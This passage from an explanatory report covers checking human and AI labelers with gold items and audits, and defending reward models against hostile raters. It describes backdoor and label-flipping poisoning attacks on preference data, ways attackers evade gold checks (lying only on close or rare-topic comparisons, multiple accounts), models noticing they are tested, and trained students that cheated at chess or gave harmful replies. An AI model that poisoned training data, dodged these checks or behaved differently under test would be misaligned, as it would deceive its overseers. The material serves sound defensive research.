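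For preferences, "honest" can mean belonging to the group whose taste the buyer wants to learn. In Meister and Valiant's example, a company has a large survey of product ratings and wants to know what full-time students like, but nobody recorded who was a student. The company can hire some students to rate a small random set of products, then use their answers to extract students' preferences from the whole survey. A company that trains an AI model is in the same position. When careful people disagree, its trusted raters determine whose taste the model learns as well as which labelers are judged to be lying, so a few experts with unusual tastes could skew the whole data set.

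### Later theory and the lack of tests

Researchers have continued to improve the theory, mostly for problems simpler than labeling. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies how to fit a linear formula to data from many sources, most of which may be unreliable. Earlier methods needed about 1/α data points from each source. The new method reduces this to any small fixed power of 1/α, but requires many more sources and longer computation. It produces a list of about 1/α candidate formulas, one of which is close to the truth. A buyer would still need trusted data to choose among them.

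Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, looked at estimating an average when most of the data may be false. The honest data points follow a bell curve in many dimensions, meaning that each point consists of many separate measurements. Earlier methods left an error larger than the typical scatter of a single measurement, even with trusted data to choose among the candidates. Chen and colleagues can make the error as small as the buyer likes, with a number of trusted points that grows as

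(ln(1/α))² / ε⁴

where ε is the accepted error in units of that scatter. For α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1 this is about 14,500, whatever the number of dimensions. A buyer who ignored the untrusted data and averaged trusted points alone would need about 100 per dimension, so the method saves trusted work only above roughly 145 dimensions. It also needs an amount of untrusted data that grows as the exponential of an exponential, far more than anyone could collect at these settings. Chen and colleagues note that the best achievable accuracy in semi-verified learning was still an open question in 2025.

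All these results are mathematical guarantees, and nobody appears to have tested the methods on real labels with a hostile majority. The review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) found only a few recent attempts to deal with colluding labelers. The closest experiment is in *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023), which added simulated colluders to real sets of crowd labels until half of all labels were malicious. For each item, the colluders all gave the same randomly chosen answer. Without using any trusted answers, a reweighted majority vote resisted them better than a plain one. But the experiment stopped at half, and trusted answers become necessary only beyond that point. Colluders who choose answers at random are also much easier to resist than a group that imitates honest labelers.

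## How many gold items does an AI labeler need?

Suppose the company replaces its 100 labelers with one AI model that compares all 9,000 pairs of replies. Developers already rely on such verdicts, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modeling and the filtering of machine-written data among the uses. Every gold answer now tells the company about the same labeler. If the model gets 360 of 400 gold items right, its estimated accuracy is 90 percent, with a 95 percent margin of error of

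1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) = 0.029

or about 3 percentage points either way. The same precision for each of 100 people would take 40,000 gold answers.

With a single labeler, gold items also lose their main advantage over audits, which is that one expert answer can test many people. A gold set of 400 items and an audit of 400 submitted labels each take 400 expert judgments, and the audit checks real work. Gold items become cheaper again when the company changes models, because it can give the new model the same set and pay only for the AI labels, unless the items are in that model's training data.

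### Gold for each topic, prompt and version

An average accuracy of 90 percent can hide a topic on which the model is always wrong. Suppose 2 percent of the pairs depend on the dose of a medicine, and the model picks the wrong dose every time but gets 92 percent of the other pairs right. Its overall accuracy is still 90 percent. A random gold set of 400 contains about eight dose errors, mixed in with about 31 others. In the full job, the model mislabels all 180 dose pairs, so the reward model learns to score the wrong dose higher.

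The company therefore has to score each topic separately. The table shows the number of gold items needed to tell a faulty topic from one on which the model is right 90 percent of the time, based on the earlier test-length formula with a 5 percent error rate in each direction.

| Accuracy on the faulty topic | Gold answers per topic | Gold set for 20 topics |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 220 |
| 70% | 39 | 780 |
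| 80% | 133 | 2,660 |

Even if the model has no faults, testing 20 topics at this error rate produces one false alarm on average, which the company can check with fresh items. A list of topics also can't include faults nobody has thought of, such as trouble with replies that contain tables. An expert who reads all the failures might notice what they have in common, but by the earlier 3/ε rule, the company needs about 300 random items to reliably include even one from a category that makes up 1 percent of the work.

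A gold score applies only to the model version and prompt that were tested. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists sensitivity to prompt wording and reply order among the systematic errors of AI judges. It also warns that results can become biased when a judge is better on some parts of the data than on others. The company should rerun the whole gold set after any change of model or prompt.

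A team shouldn't use the same gold items both to choose an AI labeler's prompt and to report its accuracy. If 20 prompts are all 90 percent accurate and make independent mistakes, the highest score among them on 400 items will be about 93 percent by luck. Using a separate gold set for the final check avoids this.

Some recent models also show signs of detecting that they are being tested. This is another reason to draw the gold items from real work, because a model is then less likely to distinguish them from the rest.

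### A test for replacing people

Before it dismisses its labelers, the company may want to know whether the model is a fair substitute for them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that needs no gold items, because it assumes that expert answers are too expensive to get. The model and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items. With three people, that makes 150 to 300 human labels.

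1. Set one person aside. For each item, work out what share of the other people agree with the model, and what share agree with the person set aside.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as that person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
3. Use a statistical test to check that the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus ε, an allowance for the model being cheaper.
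4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

With three people, the model has to beat two. The allowance, ε, strongly affects the result. Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as a certain person 85 percent of the time, and the person does at least as well as the model 90 percent of the time. The person is slightly better, but the model wins comfortably if ε is 0.2.

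Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them on ten data sets. At least one combination passed on nine of the ten. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the test to jobs in which different people label different items, as they do at the company. It finds that about 100 items are often enough and that models pass in about half of cases. Whether they pass depends mainly on the task.

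Passing means the model agrees with people about as well as another person would. So if all three people prefer long replies, a model that shares this preference passes easily. Spreading 100 items over 20 topics leaves five per topic, too few to find a topic that the model labels badly.

### Correcting an average with a few trusted labels

AI labels can be useful even when they are biased, if the company measures the bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a way to do this that makes no assumptions about the model supplying the labels. The estimate is

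average AI label on the unaudited items + average of (trusted label − AI label) on the audited items

Suppose each of the 9,000 pairs contains a reply from the company's old model and one from its new model, and the company wants to know how often the new model's reply is better. An expert audits 400 random pairs.

| | Expert prefers new | Expert prefers old |
|---|---|---|
| AI labeler prefers new | 200 | 40 |
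| AI labeler prefers old | 12 | 148 |

In the audited pairs, the AI labeler chose the new model's reply 60 percent of the time and the expert chose it 53 percent of the time, so the AI labels are about 7 points too favorable to the new model. On the other 8,600 pairs, the AI labeler chose the new model 62 percent of the time. The corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55 percent, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. The audit alone would have given 53 percent, with a margin of 4.9 points. The AI labels alone would have given 62 percent with a margin of 1 point, but that estimate is probably wrong.

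The company can do slightly better by giving the AI labels less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies every AI label in the formula by a number λ and notes that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ. Here the best value is about 0.72, which gives an estimate of 54.4 percent with a margin of 3.4 points. The company would have needed about 850 audited pairs to get that margin without AI labels.

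The gain depends on r, the correlation between the AI labels and the trusted ones. However many AI labels the company buys, each trusted label is worth at most 1/(1 − r²) trusted labels used alone. In the example, r² is 0.55, so the limit is 2.2. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends an r² of at least 0.4. In its simulations, an r² of 0.4 gave a gain of about 1.5 times.

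These formulas let a company plan its audit. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers who check AI ratings against experts typically don't justify their sample size, and often use convenient items. The correction requires a random sample. A gold set of obvious pairs would show a much smaller bias than the labeler has.

The method also corrects only the average. The company can use it to judge whether a batch is good enough to use, or to compare two models. It can't use it to correct individual labels, because the method doesn't show which of the 8,600 unaudited labels are wrong. This matters for a reward model, which trains on individual labels.

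### The factor-of-two limit

Companies most want help from AI labelers when they test a new model, which may be better than the labeler. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the labeler is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of correcting the labeler's bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

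Suppose a new model answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a judge grades those answers with 90 percent accuracy. The judge makes 100 mistakes. At best, it catches all 100 wrong answers but also marks 100 right answers as wrong, so half of its 200 "wrong" verdicts are false. In this best case, r² is 0.44, and each trusted label is as informative as 1.8 trusted labels without the judge. If the judge's mistakes are spread evenly over right and wrong answers, that figure falls to 1.6.

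Dorner and colleagues prove the general result in two steps. They first show that, for right-or-wrong scores and random samples, no unbiased method beats the weighted correction described above, so the gain can't exceed 1/(1 − r²). They then show that r² is at most ½ whenever the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the new model's answers. Under those conditions, the gain is at most a factor of two.

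Shared mistakes reduce the gain further. If the new model is right on every yes-or-no question that the judge gets right, and on some others, each trusted label is worth at most 1.125 labels. Without correction, the judge also ranks such models backwards. Suppose the judge answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, and two better models get those and more right, for totals of 85 and 95 percent. The judge marks a model right whenever they agree, including when they share a wrong answer. They share wrong answers on 15 percent of the questions for the weaker model and 5 percent for the stronger one, so the judge scores the weaker model at 95 percent and the stronger one at 85.

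In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, the gain on two well-known tests of language models stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Splitting one of the tests into its 57 subjects rarely helped, and when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the gain was below two in every subject. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on which models a company uses.

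The limit depends on the judge's task being about as hard as the model's. Comparing two replies may be easier than writing a good one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model it judges, the limit rises to four. The bias can also differ between models, so the company has to measure it again for each one. Expert answers to multiple-choice questions can be reused for every model, but experts have to judge each model's written replies separately.

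The proof covers any cheap source of labels, including people. If a crowd's majority vote is less accurate than the new model, the crowd's labels can't save more than half of the expert work either.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Having several models check one another can replace gold items if the models make different mistakes, but Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that they often make the same ones. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked among the three wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

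Models from the same company, or built on the same design, shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. Kim and colleagues recommend using known answers to measure the errors of each pair of judge and judged model.

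Shared errors can have a large effect on agreement-based checks. Suppose three models are each right on 90 percent of two-way choices. If their errors are independent, any two agree on 82 percent of the items, and 1.2 percent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If any two models make half of their errors on the same items, they agree on 90 percent of the items, and 5.6 percent of those answers are wrong. The company would naturally take the higher agreement as a sign of quality. The earlier formula for estimating accuracy from agreement among three labelers would put each model at 94.7 percent instead of 90. A gold set of 400 items would probably reveal the difference.

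Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of short texts were related. Kohli compared the answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item, and calculated the number of independent votes as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and φ = 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Since the formula levels off at 1/φ, even a very large panel of similar models would be worth only about 2.6.

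| Data set | Panel of nine | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

Dawid–Skene and votes weighted by accuracy recovered at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even with access to the correct answers. On MNLI, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9 percent of those answers were wrong. A company that turned unanimous answers into new gold items would have put all those errors into its answer key. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" are minority readings. The error rate may be lower for clearer questions.

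However, questions with definite answers show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the votes alone couldn't show which one. For a company with several AI labelers, gold items are therefore most useful for finding the best model on each topic.

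### Traits that pass through correct data

Gold items can show whether labels are right, but labels and other training data may also carry traits of the model that produced them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the lists. In the later journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the owl as its favorite animal in over 60 percent of its answers, up from 12 percent. The researchers inspected many of the lists and had AI models search for the trait, but neither method reliably found it.

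In another experiment, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on insecure code. It wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and Cloud and colleagues discarded every solution with a wrong answer or any visible sign of harmful behavior. A student trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful replies to harmless questions about 8 percent of the time, and some of those replies recommended murder. The rate was less than 1 percent for students of normal teachers. Checking the mathematics against gold answers would not have revealed the problem, because every remaining answer was correct.

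A preference label contains much less information than a written solution. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether such labels could still pass a trait from the labeler to the model trained on them. A neutral student wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge picked the lists that became most and least likely when its instructions said that it loved cats. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points compared with a control, and training on the reversed choices lowered it by 7.9. The effect was weaker for pandas. However, the selection rule was designed to bring out the trait. An ordinary AI labeler judges quality, which would dilute any such signal.

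In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) came closer to normal practice by training students on a judge's whole score. Of 48 combinations of model, animal and type of text, 17 showed a clear effect. The effects were small, with a fairly typical one changing the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7 percent. Judges that favored rude or harsh answers could also pass those tendencies on to students.

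Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trace the effect to LoRA, a training method that takes less computing because it adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the rest unchanged. When they trained the whole model, the effect disappeared. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one case, a student model named wolves 50 percent of the time with the instructions used in training but 13 percent without them, close to an untrained model's 9 percent.

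However, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) passed on more complicated behavior in *Beyond Owls*. One student learned from lists of numbers to cheat at computer chess, and tried to in 58 percent of games, up from 11 percent before training. Another partly learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. These results show that the effect can carry complex traits, but they don't answer the objection of Nief and colleagues, because all the students were trained with LoRA.

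One precaution is to use a labeler from a different model family from the model being trained. Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched origins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also found no transfer of animal preferences between two families, and Kim and Choi detected none from judges of another family. But the precaution isn't complete, because *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a way of choosing preference pairs that changes unrelated models too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that found and blocked hidden traits in its own test data without harming the student's performance. Until such methods are proven on real data, companies should record which model produced each label and test the trained model's behavior directly.

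### When the model is better than the answer key

All the calculations so far treat the gold answers as correct, but experts make mistakes too. Let a be the model's accuracy and k the share of wrong answers in the key. For two-way choices and independent mistakes, the model's score on the gold set is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)k

If 5 percent of the gold labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95 percent, while a model that makes the same mistakes as the experts scores 100 percent. With a pass mark of 96 percent, the company would reject the better model. A larger gold set with the same error rate would only make the company more confident in that decision.

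Suppose the model is right 98 percent of the time and the answer key 95 percent. On 400 gold items, they would disagree on about 27, with the key wrong on about 20 of those and the model on about 8. A company that counted all 27 against the model would estimate its accuracy at 93 percent and think it made more than three times as many mistakes as it did.

Experts can fix this by rechecking the 27 disputed items, which is much less work than rechecking all 400. They should see the reasons for both answers without knowing which came from the model. They should also recheck some undisputed items, because the model and the key may share mistakes. If the model writes convincing explanations for wrong answers, rechecking could make the key worse.

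Rechecking stops helping when the experts can no longer tell who is right. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (*JudgeBench*, 2025) point out that models' answers need stronger judges as they become more sophisticated, but most existing tests of AI judges measure agreement with human preferences. A high score on such a test may mean only that the judge shares people's errors.

Some gold items don't depend on an expert being better than the model. A computer can check some answers by running a program or verifying a formal proof. Errors planted in a reply also work as gold items, even if no expert could have written the reply. But these items cover only some of the work. They can test whether a labeler notices a wrong dose or a broken program, but not whether it recognises the better of two sound pieces of advice.

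## How much gold protects a reward model from hostile raters?

The number of gold items a company needs against hostile raters depends on how many false labels it takes to do harm and how many get past the test. Experiments give rough estimates of the first, and the company can calculate the second.

### How many false labels do harm

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a rater who writes prompts containing a secret trigger word and always marks the harmful reply as better. They used models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. When 0.5 percent of the comparisons were false, the reward model scored the harmless reply higher in only 42–45 percent of test pairs with the trigger, down from 73–76 percent. The language model trained on those scores was harder to corrupt, giving harmful replies to the trigger only when about 5 percent of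 the comparisons were false, or 3 percent when the false ones all concerned one topic.

Another early experiment, *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), added false comparisons equal to 1 to 5 percent of the data, in which the preferred reply praised or criticised a chosen company or group. The reward model favoured such replies over the originals 80 to 95 percent of the time. One round of further training was usually enough to double how often the language model wrote them.

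Later papers covered more models and other attack aims. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a trigger could make 22 models mention a chosen brand, politician or subject. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) looked at raters who can change only the label and want longer answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied users who vote for false financial news. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels at random.

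| Experiment | False share of the data | Largest model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 3% | 32 billion parameters | Mentions rise by 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Kusaka and colleagues | 5% | 13 billion | Answers become 25 to 163% longer |
| Hillel and colleagues | 1% (100 added to 10,000) | 7 billion | The model picks the false news in 73% of multiple-choice questions, up from 34% |
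| Wu | 16% for a small model, 33% for a larger one | 2 billion | The average gap between the scores of the better and worse replies halves |

The effect depends on more than the dose. In one model that Fu and colleagues tested, the same 3 percent dose raised the share of answers mentioning the chosen brand by 5 percentage points with one trigger and by 97 points with another. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less in others. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the false news had little effect on open-ended answers at doses like the one in the table. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), two models were trained on comparisons of which 10 percent were poisoned, and the false preference carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

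Some attacks corrupt less of the data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites harmful behaviour when 0.5 percent of the data was poisoned under direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *SAFER* (2025) cites an attack that flipped only 0.3 percent of labels, chosen for their effect.

As a rough guide, a company should worry about its reward model once 0.5 to 1 percent of the labels are deliberately false, and about the finished language model once 3 to 5 percent are. The experiments all used models much smaller than today's leading ones, so even this guide is uncertain.

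The company won't detect the attack with the usual accuracy test of a reward model. Wu found that flipping 10 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and Rando and Tramèr saw no loss of accuracy on ordinary pairs at the same rate. Comparing several trained models with clean ones revealed the damage in Wu's experiment, but a company seldom has a model it knows is clean.

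### Whether the number or the share matters

A larger data set may not dilute false labels enough to make them harmless. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, reports the effect of adding poisoned documents to language models' initial training text. Adding 250 documents made models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters write gibberish after a trigger phrase, but adding 100 was not enough. The same 250 worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and they made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text.

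The same pattern held when they trained finished models on example answers, with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. But they did not test preference labels, for which there are reasons to expect a different result.

- The attacker wrote the poisoned documents, including the behaviour the model was to copy. A rater usually only chooses between two replies that somebody else supplied.
- Clean text almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poisoned documents. If a rater lies about medicine doses, honest raters' labels on other dose questions push the scores back.
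- The false preference has to pass through the reward model before it reaches the language model, and some of it gets lost on the way.

Direct evidence is mixed on whether the share or the number of false examples matters more. Rando and Tramèr concluded that the share does. They trained a language model for two passes on data with 3 percent false comparisons, and the attack was weaker than after one pass at 5 percent, even though the model saw more false examples. Hillel and colleagues found that the number matters more when they varied the amount of clean data around a fixed number of false votes. Their clean data was mostly about other topics, so it did little to contradict the false news.

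Souly and colleagues also left open whether the effect of poisoned documents lasts through later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) later found that it can. A model with 4 billion parameters was trained on text that was 0.1 percent poisoned, then went through three more stages of training, including one on preferences. The attack still worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20 percent of test tasks.

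A cautious company would therefore cap both the share and the number of false labels. In a set of 100,000 comparisons, 250 false labels are 0.25 percent, which isn't far below the lowest harmful shares in the experiments.

### How many lies get through before the first failed test

Suppose a hostile rater lies on a fraction ε of the tasks they don't recognise as gold, and the company removes them at the first wrong gold answer. As before, g is the gold share and ρ the recognition rate. On any one task, the two events that matter have these probabilities:

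- a false label on an ordinary item: (1 − g) · ε
- a wrong answer on a gold item: g · (1 − ρ) · ε

Dividing the first by the second gives the average number of false labels before removal:

(1 − g) / (g(1 − ρ))

If the rater has enough work to continue, the lying rate cancels out, as it did in the earlier example of nine lies at a 10 percent gold share.

| Gold share | Gold never recognised | Recognised half the time | Recognised nine times in ten |
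|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 198 | 990 |
| 5% | 19 | 38 | 190 |
| 10% | 9 | 18 | 90 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 | 40 |

Raising the gold share from 10 to 20 percent roughly halves the damage, but hiding the gold better can cut it tenfold.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

Honest raters make mistakes too, so a real company can't remove people at the first wrong gold answer. For example, suppose a job has 100,000 comparisons, each labeled once. If every account does 450 ordinary items and 50 gold items, the job needs about 222 accounts. The company removes an account at its third wrong gold answer, deletes all its labels and has someone else redo the work.

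A hostile account's false labels now survive only if it gets at most two gold items wrong. Let x = ε(1 − ρ) be its chance of getting a gold item wrong. If it makes no accidental mistakes, the average number of false labels that survive is

450ε · [(1 − x)⁵⁰ + 50x(1 − x)⁴⁹ + 1,225x²(1 − x)⁴⁸]

The three terms in the brackets are the chances of zero, one and two wrong gold answers. With gold that nobody recognises, the results are:

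| Share of tasks the rater lies on | False labels given | Chance of keeping the account | False labels that survive on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5 | 99% | 4.4 |
| 2% | 9 | 92% | 8.3 |
| 4.5% | 20 | 61% | 12.3 |
| 10% | 45 | 11% | 5.0 |
| 20% | 90 | 0.1% | 0.1 |

Hostile raters do the most damage when they lie on about 4.5 percent of tasks, which leaves about 12 surviving false labels per account. Corrupting 1 percent of the data, or 1,000 labels, would take about 81 hostile accounts, more than a third of the workforce. If the company kept the labels a rater submitted before removal instead of deleting them, a rater who lied on every task would leave an average of 27 false labels.

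If hostile raters recognise nine gold items in ten, they can lie ten times as often at the same risk of being caught. About 123 false labels per account then survive, so 8 accounts can corrupt 1 percent of the data. Corrupting 0.5 percent, which was enough to break Rando and Tramèr's reward models, would take about 41 accounts if the gold is hidden and 4 if raters recognise most of it. Corrupting 5 percent, the level at which the poisoning carried over to their language models, would take more accounts than the whole job has if the gold is hidden, and 41 if raters recognise most of it.

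The rule also removes honest people. Someone who gets 2 percent of gold items wrong has an 8 percent chance of getting at least three of 50 wrong. The chance rises to 46 percent at a 5 percent error rate and 89 percent at a 10 percent error rate. The company can therefore use this rule only with gold items that careful people almost never get wrong.

The next table varies the gold share, with 500 tasks per account and removal at the third wrong answer throughout.

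| Gold share | False labels that survive per hostile account | Accounts needed to corrupt 1% | The same if gold is recognised nine times in ten | Honest raters removed, at 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67 | 15 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 26 | 39 | 4 | 1.3% |
| 10% | 12 | 81 | 8 | 8% |
| 20% | 5.5 | 183 | 18 | 32% |

Much of the apparent benefit of 20 percent gold comes from a harsher rule, since a rater is more likely to make three mistakes in 100 answers than in 50. If the company instead removed people at the fifth wrong answer, it would lose 5 percent of honest raters, and about 10 false labels from each hostile account would survive. An attacker would need 98 accounts instead of 81. For that modest gain, the company would pay for about 25,000 gold answers instead of 11,000.

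These figures are for a hostile rater who makes no accidental mistakes and knows the best lying rate. A hostile rater who also mislabels 2 percent of gold items by accident can get only about 8 false labels through, so corrupting 1 percent of the data would take about 130 accounts.

### Lies that never meet a gold item

The budget assumes that the rater lies as often on gold items they don't recognise as on ordinary items. A rater who wants to change the model's behaviour on one subject has no reason to lie equally often on both.

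Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern medicine doses. A typical account sees four or five of them. If the company picks gold at random, about 61 percent of accounts get no dose question among their 50 gold items, and another 31 percent get only one. A rater who lies on every dose question and nowhere else has a 99 percent chance of keeping the account. The 3/ε rule from the section on judging one labeler doesn't help, because these lies aren't scattered at random.

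Assigning tasks at random protects better than random gold in this case. Each hostile account gets only about four false dose labels through, so making most of the dose labels false would take about 113 accounts, half the workforce. But this protection disappears if raters can choose their tasks or if the vendor sends all medical questions to a few specialists. Two accounts could then supply 900 of the 1,000 dose labels, and the random gold items they received would rarely be about doses.

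The company should therefore match each account's gold items to the topics of its ordinary work. A specialist who answers 450 dose questions would get 50 gold dose questions, which brings the surviving false labels back to about 12. For general raters, the company could reserve 5 of the 50 gold items for doses. A hostile account could then get about one false dose label through on average, instead of four. This works for a few sensitive topics, but 20 topics at five items each would require 100 gold items per account.

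An expert audit can cover more topics because it combines all raters' labels. By the earlier test-length calculation, checking 13 random labels on a topic is enough to distinguish a topic with 10 percent wrong labels from one with 50 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error each way. The company can learn from this that a topic is corrupted, but not who corrupted it.

Raters can also avoid being caught by gold items if they lie only on close comparisons. Gold items need clear answers, so a hostile rater who is truthful whenever one reply is obviously better will pass. Wu found that such lies also do the most harm. Flipping the 30 percent of comparisons with the smallest gap between the two replies' scores nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while flipping the 30 percent with the largest gap left it mostly intact. Adding more gold items with clear answers won't catch these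 lies. The company would need experts to audit close comparisons, and even the experts would disagree on many of them.

Gold items don't catch the attack that Rando and Tramèr studied, because the rater lies only about prompts they wrote themselves. Those prompts contain a secret trigger that never appears in the company's gold items. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write the prompt and another judge the replies. If 8 of 222 accounts are hostile and the company pairs them at random, both people will be hostile for about 0.11 percent of the prompts.

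### One person with many accounts

Eight hostile accounts may belong to one person, since people already buy and rent labeling accounts.

Multiple accounts also make gold easier to recognise. In the 100,000-comparison job, each ordinary item goes to one account, so an item that appears in two accounts must be gold. If the gold set has 180 items, someone who can compare the tasks of eight accounts before answering will recognise about 90 percent of the gold. A gold set of about 3,300 items would reduce this to 10 percent.

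The problem can be severe in open systems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined a public system in which anyone can leave feedback on AI agents. On two of the three networks studied, over 90 percent of the feedback appeared to come from accounts created to fake independent opinions. Feedback that came with a supposed proof of payment was no more reliable, because nobody checked the proof. Labeling companies pay their raters and can demand more from them, so their share of fake accounts should be much lower, but none seems to have published a figure.

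Checks on the labels themselves work badly when fake accounts are numerous. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested this on a model that several hospitals train together without sharing their records. A defence based on the typical size of each participant's contribution failed when 15 fake participants joined 10 real ones, and the model became worse than guessing. A defence that screened for suspiciously similar participants stopped identical fakes but failed once each fake added some random variation. The model stayed accurate under a rule that admitted only participants with a verified identity. This is only an analogy for preference labels, and an identity check can't stop a verified person from lying.

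Companies can combine several identity checks. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (2025) lists phone numbers, internet addresses and device records as basic measures, and government identity documents as a stronger one. *Clear Human Web* (2026) cites a proof that, without some central authority, one party can always pose as many. It also notes that demands for sensitive information scare people away. It proposes that governments check identities and issue a limited number of anonymous tokens per website, which would keep personal details from the company. A rented account would still pass most of these checks, since a real person once verified it.

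Capping the number of tasks per account limits the damage when gold fails to catch hostile raters. If they recognise every gold item and lie on everything else, each 500-task account supplies 450 false labels, so three accounts are enough to corrupt 1 percent of the data. With a cap of 50 tasks, it would take 22 accounts.

But when the gold is well hidden, a low cap helps the attacker because the company learns less about each account. An account with 50 tasks answers only five gold items. To keep the removal rate of honest raters near 10 percent, the company would have to remove accounts at the first wrong answer. Hostile accounts would then need to make up about 15 percent of the workforce to corrupt 1 percent of the data, compared with 36 percent when accounts do 500 tasks. The company should therefore let people build long records but cap how much one verified person can contribute, in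 total and on any sensitive topic.

### Buying several labels for each comparison

When each comparison gets only one label, other raters can't outvote a hostile one. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) models this limit mathematically. Its learner gets one label per item and can't repeat a question to remove a false answer. If the company buys three labels per comparison and takes the majority, a single lie changes the result only when the other two raters disagree.

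| How often honest raters choose the better reply | Chance that a lie changes the answer, with one label | With three labels |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 4% |
| 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 60% | 60% | 29% |

Repeated labels therefore help most on clear comparisons and least on close ones, where Wu found that lies do the most harm. They also triple the labeling cost. But they make repeated gold items less conspicuous, because ordinary items now appear in several accounts too, and they let the company compare raters with one another.

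Evidence for such comparisons comes from Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that correct misleading posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) replaced the ratings of 1,000 out of about 173,000 active raters with partisan, random or always positive ones. The method's reliability score ranked a randomly chosen honest rater above a randomly chosen corrupted one 96 percent of the time. All the raters had given at least 50 ratings, and every rating from the corrupted ones had been replaced. A rater who lies on only 4.5 percent of comparisons would be much harder to find. If the hostile raters coordinate and outnumber the honest ones, the company also needs the trusted ratings discussed in the section on hostile majorities.

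### Training that tolerates false labels

Some training methods try to limit the effect of false labels without finding out who gave them. One, called rDPO, assumes that a known share e of the labels are flipped at random. It replaces the usual loss with

[(1 − e) · loss for the recorded label − e · loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2e)

On average, this equals the loss on the true labels if each label has the same chance e of being flipped. A hostile rater breaks that assumption. If most dose labels are false and nearly all others are true, no single value of e is right for both groups.

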